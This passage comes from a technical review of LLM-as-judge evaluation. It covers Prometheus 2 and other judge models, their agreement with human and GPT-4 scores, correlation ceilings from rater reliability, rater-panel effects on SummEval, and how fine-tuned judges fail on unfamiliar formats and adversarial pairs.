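| Prometheus 2 7B | 74.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 85.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 94.6% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 91.0% | 79.9% | 83.1% |

The 8x7B model is three to eight percentage points behind GPT-4. In the harmlessness category of HHH Alignment, it equals GPT-4 at 96.6%, but in the honesty category it scores 82.0%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.

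On MT Bench Human Judgment, the Prometheus 2 8x7B model is 7.9 points behind GPT-4, while Auto-J, an earlier open judge, was 10.8 points behind. That reduces the gap by about a quarter, although Kim and colleagues say the Prometheus 2 models at least halve the gap between earlier open judges and commercial models on sets outside their training domain. The fine-tuned model scored only half a point higher than plain Mixtral.

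Agreement is lower when the test includes ties. Here the judge scores each response separately, and equal scores count as a tie. On MT Bench Human Judgment, the 8x7B model agrees with people 55.1% of the time, the same as Llama-2-Chat 70B, which was not trained as a judge. GPT-4 reaches 60.4%. On Auto-J Eval, the 8x7B model does better than GPT-4, with 58.4% agreement against 52.8%.

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the judge scores each response separately and the higher score wins, again leaving out pairs that people rated as ties. The 8x7B model's agreement with people falls from 85.5% to 81.5% on HHH Alignment, from 72.0% to 61.7% on MT Bench Human Judgment and from 80.0% to 66.5% on Auto-J Eval. GPT-4's agreement falls even further on Auto-J Eval, to 54.3%, probably because a pair with equal scores doesn't count as correct. The researchers treat Prometheus 2's smaller drops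 as a sign of consistency. But the lower figures are the relevant ones for someone who scores drafts one at a time and keeps the best.

The first Prometheus could only score responses separately, so Kim and colleagues had it score both responses in each HHH Alignment pair. If the scores tied, it rescored the pair until they differed. The 13B model agreed with people on 79.2% of the pairs, compared with 78.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 88.7% for GPT-4-0613. On MT Bench Human Judgment, with ties included, Prometheus 13B agreed with people 57.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 63.9% for GPT-4-0613. As on FLASK, Prometheus 13B was about as close to people as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

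### Agreement with GPT-4 doesn't guarantee agreement with people

On FLASK, the 8x7B model's scores have a correlation of 0.659 with GPT-4-1106's, which have a correlation of 0.679 with people's. These two figures alone don't show how closely the 8x7B model's scores match people's, because they are compatible with anything from no correlation to an almost perfect one.

The limits follow from the formula that gave the range for Prometheus and GPT-4 on Feedback Bench. To derive it, call the scores of the judge, GPT-4 and people $J$, $G$ and $H$, and rescale each to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's scores then consist of a part that follows GPT-4's and a remainder $u$, and people's scores consist of a part that follows GPT-4's and a remainder $v$:

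$$J = r_{JG}\,G + \sqrt{1-r_{JG}^2}\;u, \qquad H = r_{GH}\,G + \sqrt{1-r_{GH}^2}\;v$$

Both remainders also have a standard deviation of 1, and neither has any correlation with $G$. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging over all responses gives the correlation between the judge and people:

$$r_{JH} = r_{JG}\,r_{GH} + \sqrt{(1-r_{JG}^2)(1-r_{GH}^2)}\;\, r_{uv}$$

The correlation between the remainders, $r_{uv}$, can be anything from −1 to 1. For FLASK, the first term is 0.447 and the square root is 0.552, so $r_{JH}$ could be anywhere from −0.10 to 1.00.

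The measured value is 0.555, so $r_{uv}$ is about 0.19. When the 8x7B model's score differs from GPT-4's, the difference is only slightly more often towards people's scores than away from them. For the other judges in the FLASK table, $r_{uv}$ lies between 0.14 and 0.27. The bottom of the range is therefore unlikely in practice, though human scores were needed to show this.

Only implausibly close agreement with GPT-4 would guarantee that a judge also agrees well with people. If GPT-4's scores have a correlation of 0.679 with people's, a judge's scores need a correlation of at least 0.734 with GPT-4's to guarantee any positive correlation with people's. Guaranteeing a correlation of 0.5 with people's would take 0.975 with GPT-4's, which is higher than GPT-4-0613's correlation with itself on FLASK (0.835).

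Agreement with GPT-4 can even put judges in the wrong order. These are Pearson correlations on FLASK:

| Judge | With GPT-4-1106 | With people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.462 | 0.449 |
| Auto-J 13B | 0.430 | 0.473 |

Of the three judges, the one that best matches GPT-4 matches people worst, and vice versa. Spearman correlations show the same reversal. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a researcher choosing among them by agreement with GPT-4 would have had no reason to pick Auto-J.

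### How much agreement depends on the task

A single judge's agreement with people can vary widely between tasks, which one overall correlation doesn't show. On BiGGen Bench, the 8x7B model's correlation with people is 0.61 for planning but only 0.37 for theory of mind (questions about what other people think or feel). GPT-4-1106 has the same pattern, with 0.68 for planning and 0.42 for theory of mind.

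Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, examined this variation on a larger scale. They assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 older datasets with over 70,000 items that people had judged, and had 11 language models judge them. Where possible, the models got the same instructions as the human raters. The models included Mixtral 8x7B but no fine-tuned judges such as Prometheus. The table gives Spearman correlations for some of the datasets with graded scores.

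| What people judged | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning on school mathematics problems | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Chatbot replies (Persona Chat) | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| English-to-German translations, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Chinese-to-English translations, 2023 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
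| Average of all 15 graded datasets | 0.50 | 0.38 |

GPT-4o's average correlation of 0.50 is a poor guide to any one of these. Its correlation also varies within the same kind of task, and is 0.59 on one set of news summaries but 0.35 on another.

Agreement also depends on the property being judged. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 matched people best on whether a sentence is acceptable and how wordy a text is, while the two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. All the models matched people poorly on how engaging a text is, and agreement on safety was even lower. On one set of conversations rated for safety, GPT-4o's kappa was −0.24, which means it agreed with people less often than expected by chance. This is partly because models sometimes refused to judge such material or gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced those outputs with random ones.

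Every model's judgements matched people's more closely on human-written text than on model-written text, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for grading chatbots. Asking the models to reason before answering didn't reliably improve agreement. Bavaresco and colleagues advise checking a judge against human judgements on the specific task before using it. They add that agreement may not be enough, because people and models can share a bias.

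### Where judges differ from people in a consistent way

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, looked for patterns in the disagreements. They tested Prometheus 2 8x7B and five other judges on BiGGen Bench and on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. Their statistical model assumes that people's scores reflect an underlying quality $Z_{\text{human}}$, and that the judge's scores reflect the same quality plus the effect of measurable features $X$, such as length or formatting:

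$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta\, Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma^{\top} X$$

A negative entry in $\gamma$ means that the judge gives less credit for a feature than people do. Prometheus 2's entry for length on BiGGen Bench was −0.74. So if people think equally well of two responses that differ in length by one standard deviation but match on the other features, the odds that Prometheus 2 scores the longer one above any given level are about half the odds for the shorter one. The other five judges also gave longer responses lower scores than people did.

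This is compatible with the common finding that model graders favour long answers. A judge may favour them less than people do, and correcting its preference for length would then take its scores further from people's. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that earlier work on length compared averages for whole models, while theirs compares individual responses.

On Chatbot Arena, Prometheus 2 also gave less credit than people did for creative or engaging answers and more for bold text. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and the three other judges had the same three differences. This suggests that replacing Prometheus 2 with another judge, or averaging several, wouldn't remove them. The researchers found no significant differences on technical questions alone, though the smaller sample made differences harder to detect. The results are associations, so the cause could be something else that goes with length.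 The judges had no reference answers, and Prometheus 2 might behave differently with one.

The published correlations for Prometheus come from several different groups of raters, and a judge's agreement with people can depend heavily on which group is used. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) illustrates this with SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers scored separately on four qualities. The scores of one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' averages but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'.

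The experts' scores predicted the crowd workers' scores no better than the judge's did, so a weak judge doesn't explain the gap. The crowd workers also agreed with one another fairly well, so they weren't scoring at random. But the two groups differed in procedure as well as membership. The experts scored in two rounds and could see each other's first scores before the second, which may account for part of the gap.

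Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite, with all their models matching non-experts better than experts. However, their experts and non-experts rated different datasets, so the tasks differed as well as the people. Narayanan compared raters on the same summaries, which is stronger evidence that the choice of raters can change a correlation, but the comparison covers only one dataset and one family of judges.

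## How high could the correlation with people go, and with which people?

No judge model can reach a correlation of 1 with human scores, because those scores are partly noise. If three people give a response 3, 4 and 4, three others of the same kind might give it 4, 4 and 5, and a judge can't predict which three the researchers hired. It is therefore fairer to compare Prometheus 2 8x7B's 0.555 on FLASK with the correlation ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect judge could reach, than with 1. The ceiling depends on how many people scored each response and how closely they agree.

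### Reliability and the ceiling

Let $H$ be the score that a panel of people gives a response and $J$ the judge's score. Each consists of a stable part and a random error:

$$H = T_H + e_H, \qquad J = T_J + e_J$$

$T_H$ is the average score that an endless supply of similar raters would give, and $T_J$ is the judge's average over endless runs. Reliability, $R$, is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from the stable part, so $R_H = \mathrm{Var}(T_H)/\mathrm{Var}(H)$. Random errors have no correlation with anything, so the covariance of $H$ and $J$ is just the covariance of $T_H$ and $T_J$. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

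$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_H\,R_J}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the stable parts. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. A perfect judge would output $T_H$ itself without any noise, which makes $r_{\text{true}}$ and $R_J$ both 1 and leaves a ceiling of $\sqrt{R_H}$.

The reliability of a single rater, $R_1$, is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same responses. Averaging $k$ raters divides the error variance by $k$ and leaves the stable part alone, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula:

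$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

Narayanan estimated these quantities for SummEval, the set of 1,600 news summaries. For the experts' scores on coherence, $R_1$ is 0.559. Three experts together have a reliability of $1.677/2.118 = 0.792$, so the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.792} = 0.890$. The same formula gives the other rows.

| Raters per summary | Reliability of their average | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
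| 1 | 0.559 | 0.748 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.890 |
| 5 | 0.864 | 0.929 |
| 10 | 0.927 | 0.963 |

Narayanan's judge, Qwen2.5 32B, had a correlation of 0.568 with the three experts on coherence. Dividing by the ceiling raises this to 0.64, so noise in the experts' scores explains only 0.07 of the 0.43 gap between the judge's correlation and 1.

This estimate of the ceiling may be too low. In the same data, one expert's coherence scores have a correlation of 0.722 with the average of the other two, higher than the 0.63 implied by an $R_1$ of 0.559. This is possibly because the estimate of $R_1$ counts constant differences in strictness between experts as noise, even though those differences wouldn't lower a judge's correlation with the experts' average. If so, the ceiling is closer to 0.92.

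### Estimating a ceiling when the ratings are uneven

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every response has the same number of raters and that people disagree equally about all of them. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, drops both assumptions. If item $i$ has $m_i$ ratings with variance $s_i^2$, and $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is the variance of the items' average ratings, then

$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2/m_i}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}}$$

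The subtracted term is the noise left in the averages. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three or more ratings each.

The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between two similar panels, because both panels are noisy and a perfect judge is not. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters of four speech, film and music datasets in half. The squared ceiling and the correlation between the halves were 0.798 and 0.801 on one set of speech clips, 0.734 and 0.728 on film ratings, and 0.258 and 0.297 on another speech set, which was the worst match.

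In one example from speech quality, an automatic model had a correlation of 0.873 with people on 2,500 clips, where the ceiling was 0.954. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.392, but the ceiling was also lower, at 0.701. If the model had reached the same fraction of the ceiling on these clips as it did overall, its correlation would have been 0.64. Noisier human ratings therefore explain about half of the drop, and the model's weakness on these clips explains the rest.

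Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derived essentially the same ceiling and computed it for 18 tests in which people rated speech, images or video from 1 to 5. It ranged from 0.86, in a test with about 3.5 votes per item, to 0.99, in tests with over 20. Pieper and Voran also estimate the variance of the votes for the many datasets that publish only average scores. They model votes as binomial, with a variance of $(Y-1)(5-Y)/4$ when the true quality is $Y$, so votes vary most in the middle of the scale and not at all at the ends. On the 18 tests, ceilings from this model were within about 0.02 of those computed from the actual votes.

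These are expected values, so a judge can exceed the ceiling by luck on one dataset but not consistently. Text may also be harder to rate consistently than sound or pictures. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), the reliability of a single person's ratings was 0.49 to 0.55, so the ceiling for a judge's correlation with one such person is 0.70 to 0.74.

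On FLASK, GPT-4-1106 reached a correlation of 0.679 with the same human scores, so the highest achievable correlation is probably at least that high. Prometheus 2 is well below it, so noise in the human scores probably explains only part of its shortfall.

### Noise in the judge's own scores

The judge's randomness lowers $R_J$, which is roughly the Krippendorff's alpha that Kim and colleagues report for three runs of each judge.

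| Judge | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Fine-tuning made the two base models somewhat more consistent, but larger models were generally more consistent. Even if the human scores had no noise, their correlation with a single run of the 7B model on FLASK could be at most $\sqrt{0.60} = 0.77$. With a panel as reliable as the coherence experts, the limit would be 0.69 for the 7B model, 0.79 for the 8x7B model and 0.81 for GPT-4-1106.

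Removing the judge's noise would erase the larger Prometheus 2 model's slight advantage on FLASK, where the published correlations with people are 0.545 for the 7B model and 0.555 for the 8x7B model. The 7B model's scores are noisier, so it should gain more from averaging many runs. If the published figures are for single runs, the correlations without that noise would be 0.70 for the 7B model and 0.63 for the 8x7B model. If Kim and colleagues averaged each response's three scores first, the correlations would be 0.60 and 0.58.

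That is a prediction, but the formula came close in the one case where it can be checked. With the reliability taken from FLASK, it predicts that the 8x7B model's correlation with people on BiGGen Bench would be 0.508 after three gradings, and the measured correlation was 0.502.

Turning off random sampling makes a judge give the same score every time, but that score still depends on which of many possible comments the judge happens to write.

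A judge can also score consistently and still be wrong. Claude 3 Opus is more consistent than GPT-4-1106 on FLASK but matches people less well. Noise in the human scores can't explain the weak agreement that Tiwari found for two local judges, since the nine annotators' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967.

Kim and colleagues checked whether pairwise rankings were transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A. Prometheus 2 7B was consistent in this way in 97.6% of cases and the 8x7B model in 96.8%, compared with 95.7% for GPT-4-1106 and 87.1% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The test used data of the kind made for the Prometheus models, in which each response was written to deserve a different score, so a consistent order was unusually easy to find.

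### Splitting responses by how far people agree

Researchers often validate a judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) concludes that its judge model meets this standard. Six annotators each checked 30 responses for violations of a rubric, and Cohen's kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the annotators and 0.76 between pairs of annotators.

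A perfect judge should agree with people better than people agree with each other, because each person's scores are noisy. On coherence in SummEval, two experts' scores have a correlation of 0.559, while a perfect judge would reach 0.748 with one expert and 0.890 with the average of all three. Qwen2.5 32B reaches 0.568 with the panel, well below the 0.722 that a single expert reaches with the average of the other two, so it falls short of human-level agreement even though 0.568 is slightly above 0.559.

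Elangovan and colleagues found a further problem with comparing overall figures. They grouped the items in several datasets by how many raters chose the most common label, then compared people and the judge within each group. In one of the datasets, MNLI, five people labelled each pair of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge.

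| Items in MNLI | Share of items | Between people | Judge's majority with people's majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems to match people slightly better than they match each other. But on the items where all five people gave the same label, it gave a different one 11% of the time. Most of these differences aren't random, since the judge's repeated runs agreed closely on those items (alpha = 0.97). In a similar dataset, one sentence describes three women in dress suits walking by a building, and another describes three women travelling by foot. All five people said that the second follows from the first. Llama 3.1 8B said every time that one can't tell whether it does.

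The overall figure hides such errors because items that divide people lower the agreement between people more than they lower the judge's agreement with people. Suppose two people answer a set of yes-or-no questions and agree on half of them. A coin flip would agree with either person just as often, on average. In a simulation of this kind by Elangovan and colleagues, random labels looked as good as human ones until the share of clear-cut items rose.

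However, the comparison within groups is a little unfair to the judge, because picking the items on which five people agreed guarantees an alpha of 1.00 among them, and a sixth person wouldn't match them every time. The judge's error rate on those items is more informative than the gap between the two alphas.

On SummEval, the split shows a different kind of error. These results for coherence compare the judges' median scores with the experts'. G-Eval is a method of prompting GPT-4 to grade.

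| Judge | Alpha: all | Alpha: experts unanimous | Spearman: all | Spearman: experts unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-Eval | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

On the 12% of summaries where the experts were unanimous, the judges' rankings matched the experts' better than they did overall, but their scores were no closer. This is probably because the experts agreed most about very good and very bad summaries, while Mistral never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5. The experts' median score was 5 for over 24% of all summaries. Spearman's coefficient doesn't show when a judge's scores fall in a narrower range than the experts'.

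The results are even more worrying on a set of 350 conversations that over 100 people each rated for safety. Llama 3 70B matched the majority on 43% of the conversations that divided people most, but on only 34% of those where at least 80% of people agreed. If noise in the human labels explained the low match rates, the judge should have done better where people agreed.

### Two reliable panels and one judge

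A researcher can use a ceiling to see how well a judge could match one particular kind of rater, but not to determine whether those are the right raters. Narayanan's comparison of SummEval's two panels shows how much the choice of raters can matter. The table gives the figures for each quality, with Qwen2.5 32B as the judge.

| Quality | Ceiling: 3 experts | Judge with experts | Ceiling: 5 crowd workers | Judge with crowd workers | Experts with crowd workers |
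| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.890 | 0.568 | 0.911 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.982 | 0.605 | 0.912 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Fluency | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.908 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| Relevance | 0.845 | 0.594 | 0.907 | 0.073 | 0.072 |

Both panels are good targets, judging by their ceilings. Correcting for noise raises the judge's correlation with the crowd workers on coherence only from 0.030 to 0.033. The judge would look useless to someone who had only the crowd workers' scores and fairly good to someone who had only the experts'.

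Noise correction can't detect the problem because reliability measures only whether more raters of the same kind would give the same scores. Anything the raters have in common, including a shared misunderstanding of the task, becomes part of $T_H$. The methods for estimating ceilings have the same limitation, since Cumlin assumes that a repeat panel would have similar biases, and Pieper and Voran assume that the average of enough votes is the true quality.

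Narayanan ruled out several simple explanations for the low correlation with crowd workers. Using a better judge didn't raise it. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest tested (32 billion), the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowd workers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores on all four qualities, but their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts'. They also weren't simply rewarding length.

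The experts' and crowd workers' scores vary for different reasons. Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 articles. The system that wrote the summary explains 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowd workers', no more than would be expected by chance. The article being summarised explains 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd workers' scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowd workers' scores therefore can't show which system writes better summaries, however many workers one adds. Narayanan suggests checking that a panel's scores differ between systems by more than chance before using the panel to rank them. Passing this check isn't enough, because the scores could also differ between systems due to something irrelevant, such as length.

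The cause is unknown. The crowd workers' scores could have been attached to the wrong summaries of the same article, a possibility Narayanan doesn't discuss. The scores would then still agree with each other and vary by article, but they would be unrelated to the systems and to the experts' scores. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduces the published agreement among crowd workers, but such a mix-up wouldn't change that figure. There is no direct evidence of a mix-up, and rereading a few dozen summaries alongside their scores would probably show whether one occurred.

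The experts agreed with each other more than the crowd workers did only after a second round, in which they could see each other's scores. Krippendorff's alpha among the experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, while the crowd workers, who had no second round, reached 0.49. The ceilings for the expert panel may therefore be too high, since the formulas assume that raters make their errors independently.

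Narayanan tested only one family of judges, with one prompt, on one dataset, and the prompt described the criteria in different words from those the raters saw. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval has separate scores from two groups of raters for the same responses in enough detail for such a test. Narayanan also cites a 2021 study of machine translation in which professional translators and crowd workers ranked systems quite differently, and some automatic metrics matched the professionals' rankings more closely.

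The result doesn't prove the experts right. The crowd workers were screened native English speakers earning about $12 an hour, and Narayanan warns against concluding that crowd work is poor. The narrower lesson for Prometheus is that screening raters for agreement with GPT-4, as on BiGGen Bench, probably makes them more alike, which would raise the panel's reliability without making it more representative of the people who will read the responses.

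### When more than one score is defensible

All these calculations assume that each response has a single right score, hidden by noise. Elangovan and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. Three people score a response 2, 3 and 3. One judge gives it a 2, and another gives it a 4, which nobody chose. Both are one point from the median, so they do equally well on a measure based on medians. Over three such responses, Spearman's coefficient is 0 for the judge that always picks a score some person gave and 0.87 for the judge that never does.

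A measure proposed to supplement the usual ones groups responses by their median human score, then compares the full spread of human scores in each group with the spread of the judge's scores. It ranks the better judge higher in the example, but it can miss errors on individual responses because it compares whole groups.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, trace part of the problem to how researchers ask for ratings. Criteria often allow several readings, so one person may find more than one score reasonable, which the paper calls rating indeterminacy. Most studies force the rater to choose one score. A response set instead lets the rater mark every score they would accept.

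Forcing raters to pick a single score can make agreement look lower or higher than it is. Suppose a person would accept a 3 or a 4 for clarity and picks 4 when forced to choose. A judge model that rates the same two scores as acceptable but outputs 3 appears to disagree with the person, although it doesn't. Another model that rates 4 and 5 as acceptable and outputs 4 appears to agree perfectly, although the person would reject a 5. If the way raters or models choose between acceptable scores is systematic, adding more raters or responses won't correct the resulting error.

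Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice ratings yielded one that performed 31% worse than a judge chosen with response sets. Prometheus learned from data with exactly one correct score per response, so it wasn't trained to express that two scores are equally acceptable.

How researchers combine several experts' ratings has a similar effect. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The 83% figure describes the judge better if the experts' differing verdicts are all defensible, but the 51% figure is better if one verdict is right and the others are mistakes.

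Disagreement between raters can be a mistake or a real difference of opinion, depending partly on the criterion. In SummEval, a single expert's reliability is 0.90 for consistency with the article and 0.45 for relevance. Taste matters little when checking whether a summary contradicts its article, so a rater who differs from the rest has probably missed something, and averaging reduces the effect of the mistake. Which content is important depends more on the reader. An average relevance score of 3 may mean that everyone found the summary mediocre, or that half the readers would give it a 5 and the other half a 1.

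Low agreement can come from real differences of opinion or from careless rating. Asking the same people to score the responses again, without seeing anyone else's scores, would help to separate the two. Someone who repeats an unusual score probably holds an unusual view, while someone who changes it was probably unsure or inattentive. SummEval's second round can't distinguish them, because the experts whose scores moved closer together may have corrected oversights or given way to their colleagues.

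## Where does a fine-tuned judge fail?

Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain all of a fine-tuned judge's errors. Huang and colleagues looked for other causes by testing JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and the first Prometheus on tasks unlike their training data. The judges did much worse when the format changed or when the worse answer looked better. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for a single task, though later results support only part of that conclusion.

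### Four judges on one another's test sets

JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two responses, Prometheus to score one, and Auto-J to do both. Huang and colleagues ran the released models on all four test sets and rewrote the prompts where a judge's usual format didn't fit. The percentages show how often a judge's verdict matched the reference, and the last two columns are Pearson correlations with the reference scores.

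| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus's set: training rubrics | Prometheus's set: new rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 | 0.384 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 | 0.386 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 | 0.591 |
| Prometheus 13B, both responses at once | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | – | – |
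| Prometheus 13B, one response at a time | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.636 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 | 0.743 |

Fine-tuned judges did worst when the grading format differed from the one they were trained on. Prometheus, which was trained to score single responses, was correct on 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs when given both responses together. Scoring each response separately and picking the higher score raised this to 54.2%, still 18 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained to compare pairs, reached correlations of only about 0.4 when scoring single responses on Prometheus's set. Auto-J, whose training included some single-response scoring, did about as well there as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

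Judges trained on pairs of responses did fairly well on each other's test sets. Auto-J trailed JudgeLM by less than five points on JudgeLM's test set and beat PandaLM by three points on PandaLM's.

The lowest figures probably reflect trouble with the output format as well as poor judgement. The rewritten prompt left out the reference answer and required two scores after a single comment, a format Prometheus had never produced in training. On Auto-J's pairs, where a tie is one of three possible verdicts, Prometheus was right only 16.2% of the time, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. Prometheus's lead on its own set is also partly artificial, because GPT-4 wrote the responses there to match the scores later used as the reference.

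The four judges also struggled with longer conversations. On MT-Bench, where a judge has to follow two rounds of questions and answers, they agreed with the reference verdicts 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4-1106.

### Wrong answers that look better

LLMBar, a test set that Zeng and colleagues released in 2023, has 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In its four adversarial subsets, the wrong response looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. If the instruction is to list three rivers and nothing else, such a pair might set the correct answer, "Nile, Danube, Mekong", against an elegant paragraph about the importance of rivers.

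| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Range over the adversarial subsets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLM 7B | 62.0% | 23–47% |
| PandaLM 7B | 59.0% | 17–43% |
| Auto-J 13B | 70.0% | 21–47% |
| Prometheus 7B | 53.0% | 17–33% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 93.5% | 64–77% |

All four fine-tuned judges scored below 50% on every adversarial subset. A judge that always picks a winner scores 20% only if it prefers the wrong response most of the time, so the low scores suggest that surface quality misled them. Prometheus's results are harder to interpret because it again had to use the unfamiliar two-score prompt, and it scored close to chance on ordinary pairs. But every subset used the same format, so the format can't explain why Prometheus scored 20 to 36 points lower on the adversarial ones.

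GPT-4-1106 also lost 17 to 29 points on these subsets, but it stayed above 50% because it started much higher. Huang and colleagues don't report how the judges' base models did before fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the preference for polished answers came from training on grades or from the base models.

The paper suggests that the bias comes from learning to generate text, because a model trained to write fluently may also prefer fluent writing. Its evidence is DeBERTa, a small model trained to output only verdicts, which scored 27% to 55% on the adversarial subsets. The improvement is modest, and the paper at one point describes the model as fine-tuned "on LLMBar". If that means it was trained on LLMBar's own pairs, the comparison is unfair.

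### When the criterion changes and the score doesn't

Prometheus is supposed to grade on whatever criterion the user supplies. Huang and colleagues tested this with datasets that each concern one property. HaluEval contains made-up facts in answers, summaries and dialogues, and ToxicChat contains toxic messages from real conversations. The judges scored each text twice, once with a prompt about the relevant property and once with their original prompt. The researchers then searched for the cut-off that best turned the scores into yes-or-no verdicts.

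| Judge and prompt | HaluEval: answers | HaluEval: summaries | HaluEval: dialogues | ToxicChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus 7B, specific | 47.9% | 44.5% | 51.0% | 77.1% |
| Prometheus 7B, original | 48.9% | 46.6% | 53.4% | 81.2% |
| Auto-J 13B, specific | 58.3% | 53.1% | 63.1% | 87.4% |
| Auto-J 13B, original | 59.6% | 53.5% | 64.5% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 72.5% | 72.0% | 84.5% | 94.5% |

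Telling the judges what to look for made them slightly less accurate in every column. Huang and colleagues conclude that both models had lost the general ability to understand instructions.

One of their own results contradicts this. On SALAD-Bench, where the judge picks the safer of two responses, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so the criterion evidently had some effect on its judgments.

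Another possible explanation for the HaluEval results is that the judges couldn't do the task under any prompt, even one with a good rubric. To notice an invented fact, a judge has to know the truth or find the contradiction in a source text. Prometheus's accuracy on summaries was 44.5%, worse than always giving the more common label, which would be right at least half the time.

Prometheus does use rubrics on responses like those in its training data. Training it without rubrics lowered its correlation on new rubrics by 0.10. A better test would have the judge score the same response on two criteria that should give different results. The photosynthesis answer, for example, deserves a high score for accuracy and a middling one for clarity to a child.

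Huang and colleagues found clearer evidence of lost flexibility when they asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasons before giving a verdict. Both still gave the verdict first, as they had been trained to do. The same request raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about three points on JudgeLM's pairs and six on PandaLM's.

Adding a few graded examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's pairs from 68.2% to 41.1%. But GPT-4-1106's accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so fine-tuning may not explain all of JudgeLM's drop.

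### Is the judge only a classifier?

A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories and can't follow instructions about how to sort them. To test whether fine-tuned judges are really classifiers, Huang and colleagues trained three new models on each of the four judges' datasets: a Vicuna chatbot that writes its verdict as text, a version of it that outputs only a verdict, and DeBERTa, which is about a twentieth of Vicuna's size.

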